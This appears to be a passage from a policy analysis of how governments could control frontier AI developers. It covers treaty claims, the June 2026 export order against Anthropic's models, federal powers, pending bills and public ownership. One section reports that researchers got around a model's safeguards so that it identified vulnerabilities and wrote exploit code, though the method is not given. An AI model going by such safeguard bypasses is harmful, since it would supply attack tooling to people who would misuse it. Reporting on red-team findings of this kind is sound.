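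The precedent would be a greater risk to the government than the fund's $9 billion. If a court ruled that the halt had taken Anthropic's property, and measured the loss by the same 30 per cent fall in the share price, compensation for the whole company would be about $450 billion. Other developers would then bring their own claims.

### A claim under an investment treaty

Many investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration. They require compensation when the state takes an investor's property (direct expropriation) and when a government measure has much the same effect but leaves the investor with legal ownership (indirect expropriation). A permanent ban on a company's only product might count as indirect expropriation. Under recent American agreements, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare, such as health and safety, are not indirect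 expropriation except in rare circumstances.

The investor's home country therefore matters a great deal:

| Home state | Agreement with the United States | Can the investor start arbitration? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia | Frameworks for trade and investment talks | No |
| Singapore | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004 | Yes |
| Oman | Free trade agreement, in force since 2009 | Yes |
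| Japan | Treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation (1953) | No, but Japan could go to the International Court of Justice |

A fund from Abu Dhabi, Qatar or Saudi Arabia would have no treaty claim of its own. It could move its shares to a subsidiary in Singapore, but the United States could deny treaty protection to a foreign-owned shell company with no substantial business in Singapore. The claim could also fail if the fund moved its shares after a dispute became foreseeable. In 2015, arbitrators dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia over plain cigarette packaging as an abuse of rights, because the tobacco company had put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when it could already foresee the dispute.

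GIC could at least file a case, because Singapore's agreement treats shares as an investment. It would then have to overcome the rule on public welfare and the security exception, which lets each government take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security. That wording leaves most of the judgement to the government. Japan's older treaty exempts necessary measures without adding "it considers", so an international court would have more room to disagree with the US government.

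Arbitrators under the Singapore agreement could not suspend the halt. They could award damages or order the return of property, and the government could choose to pay instead of returning it.

Such claims can still be expensive. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany set deadlines for closing its nuclear power stations. Vattenfall, an energy company owned by the Swedish state, began arbitration in 2012 and sued in the German courts. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to four companies, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall. Vattenfall dropped its case, and the settlement did not extend the reactors' operation.

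An AI treaty could reduce this risk by barring claims over the halt by investors from member states. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, set a precedent by letting governments refuse arbitration over their tobacco controls. Investors would keep their rights under the American Constitution even with such a clause, because no treaty can override the Constitution.

### Pressure from an investor's government

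The fund's government could complain without a legal claim. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so the same person could speak for both the shareholder and the government. The UAE could also threaten to slow the $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States that it promised in March 2025 to make over ten years. Officials already mix investment with diplomacy. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reports that MGX made its gain while a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies.

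The UAE might have more leverage as a host of data centres than as a shareholder. G42 is building a large complex near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. If the UAE stayed outside the treaty, it could offer to host training runs that American law no longer allowed in the United States. Other countries would then want the American ban to cover American companies' work abroad, or want the UAE to join. The UAE could ask for concessions in return, such as an exemption for its existing data centres or more chips after the halt.

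But Washington would have leverage of its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain. The UAE would need further American licences to expand or replace its equipment, and the United States could refuse them if the chips would be used for banned training runs.

Japan's government does not own SoftBank, but it might apply pressure because a halt could hurt the company badly enough to worry ministers. In *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, Singh (2026) values SoftBank's OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion. SoftBank has also borrowed $10 billion through a loan with safeguards tied to those shares, and has committed billions more to data centres that OpenAI is expected to use. SoftBank's own shares dropped by as much as 16.58 per cent during a general fall in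 technology stocks on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). Tokyo could reasonably ask for a delay or financial help if a halt threatened to do more damage than that.

### Are foreign shareholders harder to overrule than American ones?

Domestic shareholders have far more money at stake than foreign ones. On Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google together own fourteen times as much of Anthropic as the fund in this example, and they could also lose computing sales during a halt. American investors can lobby their own representatives and give money to election campaigns, while federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing. A president who could get the halt through Congress despite domestic investors' opposition would probably not abandon it to protect a Gulf fund's 2 per cent stake.

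Foreign governments, however, have bargaining power that Amazon lacks. Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, and the UAE could refuse to sign the treaty. Javier Capapé, who edited the IE University study, says states increasingly use sovereign funds to carry out national strategy. The study counted $220.4 billion of sovereign fund investment in the United States over the 18 months to December 2025, much of it unrelated to AI. A president might let MGX lose money but still hesitate to endanger the wider relationship with the UAE.

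This political argument is more convincing than the legal one, but the shares add little to it. Qatar would still have its air base and the UAE its data centres if neither had invested in Anthropic. Their holdings give them another reason to object, and perhaps better access to the people drafting the rules, so they are more likely to win a delay or an exemption than to prevent a halt.

MGX may also have less reason to object to a halt than its gain on Anthropic suggests. It has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it would worry less about which of them is ahead than an investor in only one would. A halt that applied equally to all three would reduce their earnings from new models but could save them some of the enormous cost of competing. MGX would probably care most about whether Chinese developers had to stop too.

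## What legal powers do governments have over private AI developers?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market for more than two weeks. The Commerce Department used an export law because no American statute clearly lets an official stop a company from releasing or training a model. A president who had promised other countries a limit on training would need a power the department did not have.

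A government might want to control four things a developer does: training a model, using it internally (often to write code for the next one), releasing it, and choosing which customers get access. Power over one may give no power over the others. For example, a company that cannot sell a model to foreigners can still use it internally, and a company that cannot release a model can still train a larger one.

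### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

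Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

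On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

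Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

The company's later tests support part of its case. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. These are the company's own results, though, and officials may have worried less about this workaround than about what the next one would make possible.

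On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

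The company also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to test them. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable returned on 1 July.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let officials send a company an "is informed" letter privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's action was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

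Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence where an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The second provision is an odd basis for this order because the order covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians.

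Many lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable customer receives only answers to questions, not the weights. The department had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

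The department could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, or training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export of the source code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". On this view, officials might treat some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters did not work.

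A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have given the court a reason to dismiss the case without ruling on the department's authority.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already complained about the process. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice before treating the models as an emerging technology, and whether it had tested competing models by the same standard. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter did not require one.

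The R Street Institute made a more practical objection, that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This applies better to published weights than to Fable, because Anthropic controlled access to the running model and could cut it off worldwide in an evening.

### How officials screened OpenAI's customers

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first request that an American AI company restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of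 its most powerful model* (2026) reported that, in practice, OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration lifted the restrictions on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, after what the company called a green light from the government.

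OpenAI had agreed to the limited launch but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The company had no clear legal duty to accept. But the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's models, and OpenAI was preparing its own share sale. Few companies in that position would want to risk refusing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime".

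Officially, there was no such regime. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process and expressly disclaimed any licensing or permit requirement for AI models, according to Alston & Bird. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The administration finished the details in August but did not publish them. Even the threshold for which models qualify is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The process may help protect American computer networks, but it could not reassure a treaty partner, who would not know which models it covered.

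### What other American laws reach

Several other laws give federal officials some influence over developers, but most were written for different problems:

| Legal power | Access | Release | Training | Internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Foreign users, on a disputed reading | Indirectly, if the company cannot separate its users | Abroad, through American chips | Foreign employees |
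| Defense Production Act | Can put government orders first | No clear power to block | Reports; perhaps the allocation of chips | Reports |
| Emergency economic powers | Some foreign users | No general power | No general power | No general power |
| Supply-chain designation | Government agencies and contractors | No | No | No |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to make industry serve national defence. The president can use it to require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. According to press reports, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's usual restrictions. A treaty would instead require the government to make companies stop work.

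Two other parts of the act might be more useful. The first lets officials demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A later president could probably restore the reporting requirement without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. The second lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. A government could argue that this covers chips and data centres, and so use it to deny a large training run the computing power it needs. No president has tried this, and a developer would certainly challenge it in court.

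The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act exempts "informational materials", and the customer who sued in June argued that Fable and its answers fall within the exemption. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so judges may hesitate to find another broad power in it. The act would also be of little use against an American company that trains a model in the United States for American customers.

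After the February dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon used procurement law to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote these rules mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued designations under two statutes. In March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended one designation and the president's instruction to agencies to stop using Claude. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, which was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

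Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious. Even if Anthropic loses, the law governs only what the government and its contractors buy. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, ruled out the company's return as a supplier and said that export controls could restrain AI laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He was probably right to trust export controls more, since Anthropic had kept growing without the Pentagon's business.

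Export law applies more directly to training when the chips are abroad, so American officials have clearer authority over a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia than over an American company's run in Texas. A new Commerce Department rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

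State law fills a little of the gap. Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. California's main law, from 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. California can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law does not let it forbid a training run.

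### The European Union and China

The European Union has a more complete system. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can do this without a court's permission, although the developer can appeal to the EU's courts.

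The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, so the maximum lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company such as Anthropic. A fine in 2026 would be based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and could reach about $138 million, less than the company earned in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion.

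The EU's powers under the AI Act depend on the European market. The act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on sale, so a developer could train a model in America and use it only internally without coming under most of the rules. A company could also withdraw from Europe, at some cost. The Commission learns about some models early because developers must notify it within two weeks once they know that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The EU could therefore more easily keep a promise about which models Europeans can buy than one about training.

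China requires permission earlier in one respect, because a public chatbot needs a security assessment before launch. Regulators can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. On paper, the measures leave training and internal use almost as free as European law does.

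In practice, Chinese officials can go well beyond the published rules. In September 2025, according to press reports, the country's internet regulator told large domestic technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A similar instruction could probably stop a training run, but it may leave no public record, and officials can withdraw it without announcing it.

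### The bills before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to giving the United States authority over training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. With such a law, a president could promise that nobody in the United States would build the banned systems.

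The list of precursors is the bill's weak point. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. A narrow list would let developers continue most of their work, while a broad one would turn many businesses against the bill. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be easier to defend politically, but inspectors would have to watch how companies use models internally, where American law now gives them the least access.

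Anthropic wants a much weaker power. Days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. But the company was circulating a confidential bill in Congress under which officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the bill on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

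After the events of June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. A court would have made Lutnick produce evidence, and Anthropic's tests might have persuaded the judge. But because the law requires proof of imminent catastrophe, it would be almost useless for enforcing a treaty that caps training. Governments would agree to a cap because they could not tell in advance which models would be dangerous, so officials would rarely have that proof before a training run finished.

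Other proposals would add less. The Remote Access Security Act would give orders like Lutnick's a stronger legal basis but would still cover only foreign use. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework for AI and override state laws on model development for three years, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka. If the federal rules were weaker than California's, the government would know less about developers than it does now.

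### Could the companies slow down without a law?

Developers could in theory agree among themselves to limit training, without Congress having to legislate, but American antitrust law makes this risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, arguing that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

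The subscribers have a difficult case on those facts because they have to prove an agreement, and several executives can hold the same opinion without having made one. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

A real agreement would carry much more legal risk for the companies. If they privately agreed not to train above a certain size, a court could treat this as competitors limiting what they offered their customers. They could not count on safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the law did not let competitors decide for themselves that competition was bad for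 the public.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a statute have not conspired with one another. A narrower option is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those that follow the terms a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the coronavirus pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. They would have to argue that a slowdown also served national defence, and any company could still decline to join.

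### How close is this to a standing licence?

A standing licence would require every developer to get permission before starting work, with decisions made on published grounds and inspectors overseeing the work. British shipbuilders faced a similar system after 1922. No major AI power requires such a licence for training. China requires approval for some public services and the EU can examine models, but both systems focus on what reaches the public.

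The United States has come closer to controlling private AI developers in practice than its statutes suggest. Within a month, officials delayed one leading model, withdrew two others and negotiated conditions with both companies. CAISI also has testing agreements with developers, who often give its staff models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026). Its staff may know more about these models than the Admiralty's staff ever knew about a private yard's designs.

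But the British could get a warrant to enter a shipyard, whereas CAISI depends on the developers' consent. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary process. The threat of an export order works on a company that wants to sell its model around the world, but a developer that kept its best model for its own American researchers, and used it to build the next one, would have little to fear from it.

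## Would public ownership of AI companies make promises more credible?

An owner can forbid work that a company does only for its own use, but an export order cannot. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each suggested that the American public should own part of the leading AI developers. All three wanted the public to share in the profits, but only Sanders also wanted control. A stake would help the government keep a promise to other countries only if it came with the right to stop some of a company's work.

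### Four forms of public ownership

| Form | Example | Could the government order a training run stopped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority stake held for income | 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel | No |
| Special share with veto rights | The "golden share" in US Steel | Only if the veto covers training runs |
| Full nationalisation | French arms factories after 1936 | Yes, at the companies it owns |
| State project that replaces private developers | American nuclear weapons after 1946 | Yes, and across the country if a law bans private training |

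The Intel stake is the largest of 30 that the Trump administration has taken, and it gives the government very little control. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government has no board seat or right to information, and that it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. If the government held a stake in OpenAI on the same terms, officials could not stop a training run and might learn about it only from public reports.

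A special share can carry more power than a large ordinary stake. US Steel gave the government one to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, the share lets officials veto plant closures and certain other decisions. Press reports said that in September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop work at an Illinois mill after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened to use the veto. That veto keeps production going, whereas carrying out an AI treaty would require a veto over starting a training run, with a definition of a run that a company could not avoid by splitting one run into two. The Chinese state's 1 per cent holding in a ByteDance subsidiary, which came with a board seat, suggests that a government can gain this kind of influence with a small stake.

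A government that owned a whole company could replace its directors and order its managers to stop work. Those orders would also cover the company's data centres abroad, where a licensing law is weak. But they would not cover anyone outside the company. Engineers who disliked the orders could resign and raise money for a new company, and the government would again need legal power over a private developer.

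A state project would make the government's promises more credible only if private training were illegal. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, compares such a ban to the prohibition on private nuclear weapons. With a ban in place, the president could promise restraint much as governments did in 1922, by not ordering the work. But the ban would itself regulate private activity, and officials would need inspectors to find violators. A government able to pass and enforce that law could cap private training without owning the companies.

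### The proposals of 2026

NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI first suggested a federal stake to Trump in early 2025. Companies would give shares voluntarily, and the government might pay the returns to American households. Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June 2026. He told reporters that a partnership between the companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing" and that people would like AI better if they profited from it. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had mentioned stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. Trump said that the United States was leading China and wanted to stay ahead, and he did not present the idea as a way to slow anyone down.

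In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5 per cent stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent too. Anthropic's 5 per cent would be worth about $75 billion at its share price of 20 November. It is unclear whether the shares would carry votes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

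Sanders proposed a compulsory transfer ten times as large. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June, would require any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a one-time tax of half its equity, in shares. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days. Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, enough at first for more than $1,000 per person.

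Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and one would be an expert in AI safety. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commissioners would block decisions that hurt Americans, and that the public must be able to "slow it down".

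Half the equity might not give the government enough control to keep its promises. If the fund received half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would have only about a quarter of the general vote, because the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent. The bill's summary calls for a proportionate share of all equity, which might include the special classes, but it does not explain how this would work for a class with only one share. Even with exactly half the votes, the fund's commissioners could block a shareholder resolution but could not elect a director alone, and companies do not put training runs to a shareholder vote. The commissioners would also be independent, so a president who had promised other countries a halt could not order them to support it.

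The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. His is the one proposal that starts from the technology's danger rather than its profits. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. He first criticizes Anthropic's draft bill, which by his account would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do more than $1 billion of damage.

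None of these plans appears to have produced a deal or a law by early December. In mid-June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (Mueller, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, 2026). Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to Reuters, as cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In late August, Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* still treated the fund as something Trump might create. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress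 ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Orders and information

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that start-ups could not protect their model weights from foreign spies, that decisions about superintelligence belonged with elected leaders and a proper chain of command, and that a secure American lead would leave time for safety work. All three arguments depend on officials running the project or at least being able to give it orders, and a 5 per cent stake without votes would not allow either.

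Full ownership would also give the government information it now struggles to get. A company's internal use of its models is the hardest activity for American officials to monitor, but an owner could read the training logs, count the chips in use and post its own staff in the building. A small shareholder would learn far less. Without needing any shares, the Commerce Department's testers already see more of some unreleased models than a shareholder would be entitled to see under Intel's terms.

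### The pressure to race

Developers hurry partly because their investors expect growth and their competitors may overtake them. If the government owned all the leading American developers, it could remove most of that domestic pressure. Antitrust law would no longer be an obstacle to a coordinated halt, because American courts do not treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as conspirators. The Treasury could also pay for computing capacity left idle by a halt, a cost that might otherwise push a company like Anthropic into default.

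Nationalising only one developer would be much less useful, and perhaps worse than nothing, since the others would keep training and the state would then have to worry about its own company falling behind. If the government owned 5 per cent of each company, it would care less about which one won, but the owners of the other 95 per cent would still want growth. None of this would relieve the pressure to stay ahead of China, which a government might feel more strongly than a company does.

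Private shareholders could demand compensation if a halt destroyed the value of their shares. If the state had already bought them all out, it would have nobody left to compensate, except perhaps suppliers. Such a buyout would be expensive, since Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion on 20 November. Sanders's tax is meant to avoid paying shareholders at all, so the companies would almost certainly challenge it in court as a taking.

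### A government that profits from growth

The most common objection to public stakes is that they would make officials reluctant to regulate. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government might avoid imposing or enforcing safety rules that lowered the value of its investment. Quartz reports a similar worry from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also expects that a government with a stake would rescue the companies if they failed. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and infers that the government would want it to grow.

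This objection is weaker than it sounds if the government's stake is small. If a halt cut Anthropic's share price by 30 per cent, a 5 per cent holding would lose about $22 billion, a little more than the federal government spends in a day. Washington already takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits in corporate income tax, which gives it a larger financial interest in their success than a 5 per cent stake would add. Pride may matter more than money. Trump has said that he "should be a stockbroker" because of the Intel deal, and a president who boasts about a rising share price would be reluctant to announce a treaty that lowers it.

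Under Sanders's plan, the sums would be large enough to affect policy. The same 30 per cent fall would take $2.1 trillion off the fund and cut the annual payment from about $1,000 a person to about $700. Payments would shrink gradually, because the bill bases them on an average of market values, but voters would eventually notice. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends, which most of the companies do not pay. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller not to expect normal dividends "for a very long time". Commissioners who had promised the public a cheque would have a strong reason to want profits soon, and their mandate includes the companies' solvency as well as public safety.

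A government that fully owned its AI companies would have the most to lose from a halt, but it could also order one. For a government that wants to keep its promise, this is less worrying than having a large stake without control. The five naval powers of 1922 had no income to lose, because battleships only cost them money. A nationalised AI industry might bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, and a finance ministry would fight to keep that income.

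### Secrecy

A foreign government has to believe a promise of restraint, and a state laboratory could be harder to watch than a private one. Anyone in Beijing can read in Anthropic's filings how much computing power it has agreed to buy. A nationalised Anthropic would have no public shareholders and could stop filing. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September and publicly accused it of gambling with people's lives, but an employee who revealed the workings of a classified project could go to prison.

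Small stakes raise a milder version of this problem. Roytburg found no consolidated public list of the government's existing holdings, which at least four agencies manage separately. If the company is private, there may be no securities filing showing what rights the government received. But a listed developer would still have to publish accounts if the government held a 5 per cent stake, so foreigners would know roughly as much as before.

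David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has a related fear about full ownership. He warned of "corporate-government fusion" and of a central government AI that could watch citizens and control what they read (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sacks was concerned about Americans' freedom, but his warning also matters for treaties. If a president secretly decided to break a training cap, a private company might leak the order or refuse it, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands over Claude. The managers of a state project would find it much harder to do either.

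Public ownership makes it harder for a government to deny responsibility. The German navy used a private company in The Hague to hide its submarine designs, and a government could similarly blame a breach of an AI treaty on a disobedient developer. It could hardly use that excuse if it ran the laboratory itself.

### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, argues against every form of public ownership. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and says that both rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and customers reject the bad ones. Once the government is a co-owner, officials have to decide which companies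 deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He expects this to reduce innovation and competition and to endanger free speech.

This seems right about full ownership but overstated about a passive 5 per cent stake. Intel's managers, for example, still choose their own chip designs. A stake in only one developer could distort competition, since customers might assume the government would favour it. Altman's suggestion that every leading company contribute would reduce that risk.

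Someone who wants a treaty would also weigh Thierer's main argument differently, because a cap on training is meant to slow one kind of innovation. A government that signed one would already have accepted some of the loss he describes. Nationalisation, however, could slow all innovation at once, including competing approaches to safety. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations to ownership, and a government would also need general regulation that covered training to keep a promise about private companies.

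### How rivals would read it

China's leaders might see a nationalised American AI industry as preparation for war. They would have some reason to, because prominent American supporters of a single national project have wanted it as a way to win the race for advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

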